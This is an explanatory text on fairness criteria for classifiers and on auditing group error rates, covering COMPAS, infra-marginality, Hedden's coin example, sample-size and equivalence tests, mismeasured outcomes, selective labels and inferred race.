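Refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it harms that applicant, so the lender should start by equalising true positive rates, the equal opportunity criterion of Hardt and colleagues. The choice is less clear if false positives also hurt applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that borrowers who default pay fees and penalties and damage their future credit. If a lender gives one group far more loans that its members cannot repay, equal true positive rates will not reveal this harm.

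Both kinds of error in cancer screening harm the patient, but a missed tumour can kill, whereas a false alarm usually means anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. Being called back for more tests therefore helps patients who have cancer but burdens those who don't. The hospital should first equalise the share of cancers it misses in each group, which also equalises true positive rates, and then check whether one group has many more needless biopsies.

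A fraud investigation burdens anyone who goes through it, and flagging an honest claim also makes one person wait for money they are owed. If an insurer's check misses a fraud, the insurer loses money but can spread the loss over all its customers.

An error can harm people other than the person classified. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so releasing a dangerous defendant often harms the defendant's own community. A lower false positive rate for a group can therefore mean more victims in that group.

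Whether to equalise one rate or both depends partly on how much the gap in selection rates should narrow. With an imperfect classifier, equalised odds makes that gap smaller than the gap in base rates. For the employer, the selection gap was 18 percentage points and the base-rate gap was 30. If the employer equalised only the true positive rate and had false positive rates of 20% and 5%, the selection gap would be the full 30 points. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, showed that the narrowing can persist when error rates are only roughly equal. If each group's true and false positive rates can differ from the overall rates of 80% and 20% by up to a tenth of those rates, the selection gap still has to lie between about 10 and 26 points. This narrowing may be welcome if the recorded outcomes understate one group's ability,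 but it moves decisions further from the true outcomes if the records are accurate.

The last choice is whether to compare the rates by their difference or their ratio. Suppose a fraud check flags 1% of honest claimants in one group and 3% in another. The difference is 2 percentage points, so for every 100,000 honest claimants in each group, 2,000 more people in the second group face an investigation. The ratio is three, which better shows how unevenly the burden falls. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When ProPublica counted only high COMPAS scores, the difference in false positive rates fell from 21 points to 11, but the ratio rose from about two to about three.

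A ratio also depends on which rate goes into it. If a cancer screen finds 99% of cancers in one group and 97% in another, the ratio of the true positive rates is 0.98. The same screen misses 1% and 3% of cancers, a ratio of three. Anyone who uses a ratio should therefore calculate it from the harmful errors. A fixed cut-off still requires judgement. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* explains that comparing a selection rate with four-fifths of another group's is a crude test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, although many practitioners treat a rate below that cut-off as a sign of illegal discrimination.

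The same predictions can even meet a criterion when it is stated as a difference and fail it when it is stated as a ratio. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, study a criterion that compares each group's average score with its base rate. In their example, the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3, and the average scores are 5/6 and 1/2. Both averages are too high by 1/6, so the groups are equal by difference. By ratio, the scores overstate the first group's risk by 25% and the second's by 50%. Stewart and colleagues proved that both versions of the criterion conflict with balanced scores.

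### Why equal accuracy is a weak choice

Equal accuracy sounds like a way to avoid these questions, but it treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable. Suppose an insurer checks 1,000 suspicious claims from each of two groups, and half the claims in each group are fraudulent:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 0 | 200 |
| Honest, flagged | 200 | 0 |
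| Honest, not flagged | 300 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 40% |

All the honest people who are investigated are in group C, and all the fraudsters who are not investigated are in group D. The two groups have the same base rate, so unequal base rates cannot explain this.

COMPAS shows a milder version of the same pattern. By ProPublica's counts, it classified 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants correctly. False positives made up 60% of its errors for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants. Equal accuracy is a reasonable aim only if false positives and false negatives do about the same harm to the same people.

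### Why exact risks can give unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to judging fairness by any rate from the confusion matrix. They start with how a decision maker should treat one person. Suppose detaining a defendant has a cost *c*, and preventing a violent crime has a value *b*. If the defendant's risk of committing such a crime is *r*, detention is worthwhile when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, that is, when *r* exceeds the threshold *c*/*b*. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50%. If costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the threshold is too. They argue that holding everyone to one standard fits the usual legal and economic ideas of discrimination better than equal error rates do.

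One threshold usually produces different error rates, even if the decision maker knows everyone's exact risk. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and there are 1,000 people in each of two groups. Half of group 1 has a risk of 0.2 and half has 0.6. Half of group 2 has a risk of 0.2 and half has 0.9. The decision maker flags the higher-risk half of each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive outcome | 300 | 450 |
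| Flagged, negative outcome | 200 | 50 |
| Not flagged, positive outcome | 100 | 100 |
| Not flagged, negative outcome | 400 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 600 = 33% | 50 ÷ 450 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 100 ÷ 400 = 25% | 100 ÷ 550 = 18% |

The decision maker did not use group membership, and people with the same risk received the same decision. The false positive rate was three times as high in group 1 because its flagged members were closer to the threshold, so more of them had a negative outcome.

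The treatment of marginal people, those right at the threshold, shows whether both groups face the same standard. An error rate also counts people far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Equalising the false positive rates would require treating people with the same risk differently. To bring group 1's rate down to 11%, the decision maker would have to stop flagging 333 of the people with a risk of 0.6, of whom 200 will have a positive outcome. To bring group 2's rate up to 33%, it would have to flag 125 people with a risk of 0.2, of whom 100 will have a negative outcome.

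Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in the Broward County data. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which gives a threshold of 25%. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalise false positive rates was to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its discussion says white defendants face the stricter rule, which is the lower threshold.) Some white defendants would be detained despite a risk below 25%, and Black communities would suffer more crime if the higher-risk Black defendants who were released mostly harmed people close to them.

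Hardt and colleagues argued that their criterion encourages organisations to collect better information about badly served groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that equalising false positive rates does this. They measured how well a model ranked defendants by AUC, the probability that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so worse information did not explain the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. They then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by pooling people at low and high risk and giving them all the pool's average. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

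A group's false positive rate can also fall because the police treat its members worse. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. If the police arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor drug offences, and none of them reoffended or received a high score, the rate would drop from 45% to 29%, even though COMPAS would still have wrongly flagged the same 805 people.

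In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extend the argument to more definitions of fairness. They conclude that these definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another available policy would do better on every goal at stake.

This objection relies on three assumptions: the estimated risks are accurate, a given error does the same harm to anyone it affects, and each decision can be judged separately. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that these assumptions can fail. For example, detention might do more harm in one group than in another, which could justify different thresholds.

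A single threshold also gives little protection against a decision maker who ignores useful information. Suppose the decision maker in the example above no longer distinguishes between the two halves of each group, so everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.4 and everyone in group 2 has 0.55. These scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 flags nobody in group 1 and everybody in group 2, giving false positive rates of 0% and 100%. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this tactic to redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods regardless of individual applicants' finances. Comparing error rates would at least reveal a possible problem that a calibration check would miss.

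The threshold also depends on whose costs and benefits count. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the interests of decision makers, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. He would instead measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

### People with coins

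Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal. The philosopher Brian Hedden uses this fact in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* to argue that fairness does not require equal error rates. He imagines that each person receives at random a biased coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms. A predictor uses each label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

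In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, ten people in each room get heads, and the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
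| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |

The predictor meets only one of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list, calibration within groups. Yet no other predictor could do better, and this one ignores the rooms. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, and that the ten other criteria are therefore not necessary for fairness.

Hedden's argument depends on the premise that the predictor is fair, meaning that it is not unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. He admits that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and the room does not affect anyone's coin. But one counterexample is enough, because he denies only that equal error rates are always necessary for fairness. He accepts that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness. His conclusion is about predictions, but he allows that the best response to an injustice may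 be to change the decisions that follow, for instance by using different thresholds for different groups.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the coin example but argue that it does not apply to most machine learning. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly and count the crimes, so it has to estimate the risk from other people's records. Viganò and colleagues argue that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which other considerations can outweigh, and that predictions from other people's data may infringe it. Such predictions might therefore have to meet further conditions to be fair, possibly including equalised odds.

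This reply depends on the moral difference between the two kinds of prediction. Even if that difference is real, it shows only that equalised odds might be necessary, and Viganò and colleagues claim no more than that. Hedden's second example does not use coins. In it, the people scored by any calibrated predictor of, say, loan defaults are assigned to two rooms at random. The predictor's error rates may differ between the rooms, although nobody is treated worse because of their room. This predictor can rely entirely on other people's records, so the source of the data cannot be what makes unequal error rates unfair. The example still leaves out any history of injustice between the groups.

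Hedden keeps calibration as a fairness criterion because a score should be equally strong evidence about a person whatever group they belong to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Hu's objection that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, cannot be calibrated for every group those people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. Calibration between named groups therefore does not guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone.

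### Grades in two classes

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) makes a related argument about decisions. A teacher marks 30 papers from each of two classes. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and a B is the positive decision. In class 1, 20 papers deserve an A, and in class 2, 10 do. The teacher gives 10 Bs in class 1 and 20 in class 2, and a fifth of the Bs in each class are mistakes. Two of the 20 papers that deserve an A in class 1 therefore get a B, as do four of the 10 in class 2, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%.

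One of the four students in class 2 complains that he would have been safer in class 1. Long replies that the teacher would have marked his paper in the same way there. He builds an argument on this:

1. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If a difference gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair.
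3. If nobody can make that complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long's numbers need a small correction. The teacher's As are right for 18 of 20 papers in class 1 but only 6 of 10 in class 2, so the teacher is not equally reliable in both classes. If 13 papers in class 2 deserved an A, 90% of the As and 80% of the Bs could be right in both classes. The false positive rates would still be 10% and 31%, so Long's point holds.

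The argument depends on its first premise, which is plausible if the teacher judges all papers by the same standard and equally well, but fails if a system is worse at interpreting one group's data. If a program misreads someone's face because its developers used few dark-skinned faces, that person has reason to want the accuracy that other people get. Long accepts that people can complain about a needlessly inaccurate tool, but he thinks the complaint should be about its accuracy.

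Long also explains why equal false positive rates seem fair. Suppose 150 people, 50 men and 100 women, are known to qualify for a trip with only 120 places. A fair lottery would give everyone the same 20% chance of missing out, so the share excluded should be the same for men and women. A court, however, does not know which defendants would stay out of trouble, so it has to act on their estimated risks.

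Long also argues that equalising false positive rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose a city gives cash to defendants with high COMPAS scores. Equalising false positive rates would mean a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Someone who first asked whom each error harms would not choose that rate, because a false positive here benefits the defendant, and the people harmed are high-risk defendants who get nothing. But equalising true positive rates would also shift money towards white defendants, because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black defendants who reoffended and 52% of white defendants who did.

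A calibrated score often gives the group with the higher base rate a higher false positive rate, but not always, although Long treats this as a general rule. In the earlier example with exact risks, group 2 has the higher base rate, 55% against 40%, but the lower false positive rate. Equalising false positive rates could therefore mean setting a lower threshold for the group with the higher base rate.

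### Unequal errors as a warning sign

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparing errors across groups, without claiming that unequal errors are themselves unfair. Equal precision or calibration helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a given score, but in her view fairness usually concerns how people are treated, so these criteria are poor measures of it. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. A large difference may mean that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

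Long's paper contains an answer to Hellman's distinction. If a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with that score would in effect apply a lower risk threshold to Black defendants. Misleading scores can therefore lead directly to unequal treatment.

Hellman's ratio also raises false alarms. Dividing the false positive rate by the false negative rate gives the following results:

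| | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Black, white) | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Exact risks, one threshold (groups 1, 2) | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Coins (rooms A, B) | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The ratios differ in all three cases, even though the decision maker in the second case knows every risk exactly and Hedden's predictor is as fair as a predictor can be. Hellman needs to assume only that a difference is more likely when something is wrong. An auditor can strengthen the evidence by checking whether base rates and the spread of risk explain the difference. Babic and Johnson King hold a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They think fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios as initial evidence that the decision maker does not.

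The two camps agree more about remedies. Hellman thinks the most promising one is to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race or sex in the model. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. She argues that US law permits the use of such traits more often than many designers assume. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar case for using sex. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would be too harsh on women.

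Lazar and Stone, also discussed in the encyclopedia, take account of history, which Hedden's rooms example leaves out. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for an advantaged group. This standard does not require equal results across groups. It is close to the worst-group criterion, which seeks to minimise the highest group error.

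### Different causes, identical statistics

Data on outcomes, scores and group labels are not always enough to identify the cause of an unequal error rate. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with different causes in which these three variables have the same joint distribution.

In the first case (the language case), group membership is linked to whether people repay loans. The lender knows what language each applicant speaks at home, which reveals their group, and knows their financial activity, which is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines both, so it raises or lowers people's scores because of their group. In the second case (the wealth case), group membership is linked to wealth, and only wealth affects repayment. The most accurate score is wealth alone, and the lender does not need to know anyone's group.

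For the mathematics, let the group *G* and the outcome *Y* each be +1 or −1, where *Y* = +1 means repayment. The groups are equally large. In the language case, the odds of repayment are e^(2*G*), which gives base rates of 88% and 12%. Financial activity *X* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who do not. Learning a person's activity multiplies their odds of repayment by e^(2*X*), so the odds become:

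e^(2*G*) × e^(2*X*) = e^(2(*G* + *X*))

The best score is therefore *G* + *X*. In group +1, scores are centred on 2 for the 88% who repay and on 0 for the 12% who do not. In group −1, they are centred on 0 for the 12% who repay and on −2 for the 88% who do not.

In the wealth case, Hardt and colleagues give wealth *W* exactly this distribution in each group, and set the odds of repayment at e^(2*W*). The best score is now *W*. Each score is equally common in both cases and corresponds to the same chance of repayment. If the lender accepts everyone with a better than even chance, the results in both cases are:

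| | Group +1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |

In both cases, equalised odds fails but the scores are equally reliable for the two groups. Hellman's ratio is also the same in both cases, and no other test that uses only outcomes, predictions and group labels can distinguish the cases.

Equalising the error rates removes the use of group membership in the language case but introduces it in the wealth case. In the language case, the lender can ignore the applicant's language and use only financial activity. In the wealth case, the best score with equalised odds is *W* − *G*, so the lender has to start treating equally wealthy applicants differently because of their group.

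Seeing the features might not help, because the numbers are also consistent with wealth being the sum of the other two features. An auditor would need to know what the features mean and what causes what, for example whether having more money would make applicants more likely to repay.

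## Measuring error rates group by group

After choosing an error rate to compare, an organisation has to estimate it for each group. The calculation only divides counts from a confusion matrix, but the counts may be too small, the recorded outcomes may be wrong, and the organisation may not know which group each person belongs to. An audit has five steps:

1. Fix the threshold before looking at the test results.
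2. Find out the true outcomes for a sample of people whose data did not help to train the model.
3. Find out which group each person belongs to.
4. Calculate each group's error rates, with an interval for each.
5. Test whether the gaps between groups are larger than chance would produce.

Careless measurement can reverse an audit's conclusion. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a common method for narrowing group gaps across eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and education. The method seemed to fail in five of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where selection rates initially differed between groups by more than 20 percentage points. Each failure turned into an improvement when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on data held out from training.

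### Intervals and sample size

For a rate *r* measured on *n* people, an approximate 95% interval is:

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

Only the people in the rate's denominator count towards *n*. For a false positive rate, these are the people whose true outcome is negative. The employer's trial included 1,000 applicants from each group, but only 200 in group B could do the job, so the true positive rate for that group is less certain than the others:

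| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% ± 3.5 | 20% ± 2.8 | 0 ± 4.5 points |
| True positive rate | 80% ± 3.5 | 80% ± 5.5 | 0 ± 6.6 points |

Both observed gaps are zero, but the trial's results are still consistent with a real gap of 6 points in true positive rates. For COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates was 21 points, with an interval from 18 to 25, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The simple formula fails when counts are small. If a classifier flags none of 20 people, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval, a better method, runs from 0% to 16%.

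An auditor should work out the necessary sample size before collecting data. Suppose the aim is to tell a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are really equal (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the power). The number of people with a negative outcome needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

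The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps require very large samples:

| Rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 2,500 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |

The employer would have to test about 850 applicants from group B to find 680 who cannot do the job. To compare false negative rates of 10% and 15%, the employer would need 680 who can do the job, which would mean testing about 3,400 applicants from that group. A hospital would need to test 68,000 people to find 680 with a disease that affects 1% of a group. Extra data on a larger group only partly makes up for a shortage in a smaller one. Even if the auditor knew the larger group's 10% rate exactly, they would need about 400 people with a negative outcome in the smaller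 group to detect a rate of 15%.

The same formula gives the smallest gap that an existing sample can reliably detect. With 100 people in each denominator and a rate of 10% in one group, the other group's rate would have to be about 25% for the gap to be reliably detectable. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes that audits report this limit and calls the range below it the "no-power zone". He uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. Using the same fixed cut-off for every group produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

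### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A significance test assumes that the rates are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. When there is little data, the test will often miss a real difference. With 100 people in each denominator and true rates of 10% and 15%, it would find a significant difference only about 19% of the time. An organisation that treated "no significant difference" as a pass would therefore have a reason to collect as little data as possible.

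An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and assumes that the real gap is at least that large unless the data rule this out. The auditor then calculates a 90% interval for the gap and concludes that the rates are equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for a gap in each direction, each at the 5% level.

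If the employer chooses a margin of 5 points, the trial establishes equivalence for false positive rates, because the 90% interval for the gap is ±3.7 points. It does not establish equivalence for true positive rates, where the interval is ±5.5 points, even though the observed gap is also zero. If both groups had true error rates of 10%, the employer would need about 620 people in each denominator for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence with a margin of 5 points, and about 3,850 with a margin of 2.

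A gap can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. With 100,000 people in each denominator, observed rates of 10% and 10.5% differ significantly, but the 90% confidence interval for the gap is only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Whether that gap matters depends on how much harm an error does, so analysts can't use a statistical test to choose the margin.

### Testing many gaps at once

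An audit that compares two error rates for each of five attributes involves ten tests. If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each gap must be significant at 0.5%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 15% then requires about 1,160 people instead of 680.

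The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports. The auditor ranks the p-values, which measure how surprising each gap would be if the rates were equal, from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the smallest is compared with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that gap and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2%, 1.8% and 4%, and the rest are above 10%. Without correction, five gaps are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four and Bonferroni keeps two. The less strict method suits an early screen for problems, which can tolerate some false alarms, but a public accusation of discrimination calls for the stricter one.

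The gap between the best and worst groups can come from chance alone, which is harder to see when a report gives only the gap. If six groups all have a true false positive rate of 10%, and the audit covers 100 people with negative outcomes in each, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 7.6 points on average. With two groups, the average difference would be 3.4 points. Combining attributes creates more groups with fewer people in each, and both changes increase the average gap due to chance.

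Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if an organisation claims equality only when every gap passes its test. However, ten independent tests, each with 80% power, would all pass only 11% of the time, even if every gap were zero.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it does not correct false records. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 innocent people in each of two groups. In one group, the authorities wrongly record 100 of the flagged people as guilty. The records for that group now show 900 innocent people, 100 of them flagged. Its measured false positive rate therefore falls from 20% to 11%, while the other group's rate stays at 20%.

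Here the records show a gap that does not exist, and they can hide a real one in the same way. If the classifier had flagged only 111 innocent people in the second group, the true rates would be 20% and 11%, but the audit would measure 11% in both groups.

The measured rate fell because the mistakes affected only people the classifier had flagged. This can happen when a flag leads to an investigation and the investigators expect to find guilt. If the authorities had instead wrongly recorded 100 innocent people chosen at random as guilty, about 20 of them would have been flagged, and the measured false positive rate would still be 180 ÷ 900, or 20%. But if the group also had 500 guilty people, of whom the classifier flagged 300, the measured true positive rate would fall from 60% to 320 ÷ 600, or 53%.

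Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict patients' medical spending. It did not use race as an input.

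The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on access to doctors, so the researchers also looked at clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

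An audit that treated spending as the true outcome would have missed this. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so the scores were roughly calibrated for spending. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to unequal access to care and to worse experiences with the health system. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

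The researchers then trained three new models in the same way but with different target outcomes:

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all spending by top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Doctors made the final decision on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

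Finding such a fault requires a second measure of the outcome that does not share the first one's bias, such as the clinical measurements used here. An auditor can also take a random sample of flagged and unflagged people from each group and have specialists who don't know the classifier's decisions determine the outcomes again. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a less demanding check, a method called AEquity that compares possible target outcomes by how well a model can learn them for each group. Its developers applied it to the health-spending problem with data on only 1,024 patients.

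### When only some outcomes are known

A decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The employer in the running example avoided it by hiring every applicant for a trial period, which few organisations can do.

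Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 540 of them repay. Its precision is 90%. But nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. If the number is *x*, then:

true positive rate = 540 / (540 + *x*)

false positive rate = 60 / (60 + 400 − *x*)

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 400, the true positive rate lies between 57% and 100%, and the false positive rate between 13% and 100%. The ranges are wider for a group that the bank rejects more often. If the bank approved only 300 of 1,000 applicants from another group, and 270 of those 300 repaid, that group's true positive rate could be as low as 28%. The bank can therefore compare precision between the groups, but not error rates.

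The most reliable way to narrow the range is to observe outcomes for a random sample of the cases where they are missing. The bank might lend to 40 of the 400 rejected applicants, chosen by lottery. If 20 repaid, it would estimate that 200 of the 400 would have repaid. The estimated true positive rate would then be about 73% (interval 67% to 80%), and the estimated false positive rate about 23% (interval 19% to 30%). An insurer can likewise investigate a random sample of the claims it did not flag. Courts can hardly use this method, because it would require releasing dangerous defendants at random.

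Some courts assign cases to judges at random. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 60%, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for many people the strict judge would have detained. Outcomes are missing for only a tenth of the lenient judge's defendants, so the range of possible error rates is much narrower. This method works only if chance decides which judge hears a case, and the lenient judge may have too few cases from a small group.

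Otherwise, the auditor can predict the missing outcomes from people with similar records whose outcomes are known. This assumes that rejected and accepted applicants with the same recorded features would have repaid at the same rate. The assumption fails if a loan officer turned people down for reasons the bank did not record. If those people were worse risks, the prediction would overestimate how many would have repaid, making the bank's true positive rate look too low.

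### When group membership is missing

Many organisations do not know the race of the people they classify. Kallus, Mao and Zhou note in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) that US lenders are not allowed to collect it for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although they can for mortgages. Health insurers often lack it because collecting it is expensive and patients may fear discrimination.

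Auditors often infer race. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses US census data on surnames and places to estimate the probability that someone belongs to each racial group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

The way an auditor uses these probabilities can change the result. Suppose an insurer checks 2,000 honest claims, half from each of two neighbourhoods. It does not know which claimants belong to group E and which to group F, but it does know each neighbourhood's make-up:

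| | Honest claimants | Members of group E | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 800 | 300 |
| South | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

One method puts everyone in their most likely group, so everyone in North counts as E and everyone in South as F. Another counts each person in North as 80% E and 20% F, and each person in South as the reverse. The results differ, and both are only single points in a wide range of possible answers:

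| | False positive rate, E | False positive rate, F | Gap (E minus F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely group | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Weighting by probability | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| Everything the data allow | 10% to 40% | 0% to 30% | −20 to 40 points |

Weighting measures the gap correctly if the insurer flags both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood. In that case, assigning people to their most likely group overstates the gap, because it treats the difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) traces earlier overestimates of lending gaps to this kind of assignment, and finds that the bias also depends on the probability threshold for assigning someone to a group. But if the insurer flags members of E more often than their neighbours in F, weighting understates the gap.

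The range in the last row comes from counting. In North, 300 of the 1,000 people were flagged and 800 belong to E. Only 200 people there are outside E, so at least 100 of those flagged belong to E, and all 300 might. In South, between 0 and 100 of the people flagged belong to E. The insurer therefore flagged between 100 and 400 of the 1,000 members of E, and the rest of the 400 flagged people belong to F. We can't tell from these data which group has the higher error rate.

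Kallus and colleagues proved that such ranges generally remain however much data an auditor collects. Narrowing a range to a single value requires either a proxy that perfectly predicts group membership or outcomes, or a strong assumption such as equal treatment within each neighbourhood. Error rates are harder to determine than selection rates because a census covers all residents and does not show how many honest claimants each group has. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the insurer knows the group make-up of its honest claimants.

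A better proxy narrows the range considerably. If North were 98% E and South 2% E, the gap would have to lie between 16 and 24 points. In real data, Kallus and colleagues found that location and income left a wide range for racial gaps in mortgage approval, whereas genetic data gave a narrow range for gaps in the dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner. They also show how to add a confidence interval to the range to allow for sampling error. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops a related method for outcomes and group membership held in separate datasets, which works even when the information the datasets share is inconsistent.

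*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) links voter records to insurance data in North Carolina and finds that errors in inferred race vary with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions. As a result, an estimate for one group partly reflects the effects for others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) hides a known attribute in income data on 30,162 people and uses a proxy to estimate three combinations of group gaps. The estimate is close for the combination that the proxy identifies best (0.034 against a true value of 0.028) but far off for the other two.

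*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that equal error rates for inferred groups do not guarantee equal rates for the real ones either. Suppose the insurer flagged 200 people in each neighbourhood, all from group E. The false positive rates would be equal across neighbourhoods, but they would be 40% for E and zero for F.

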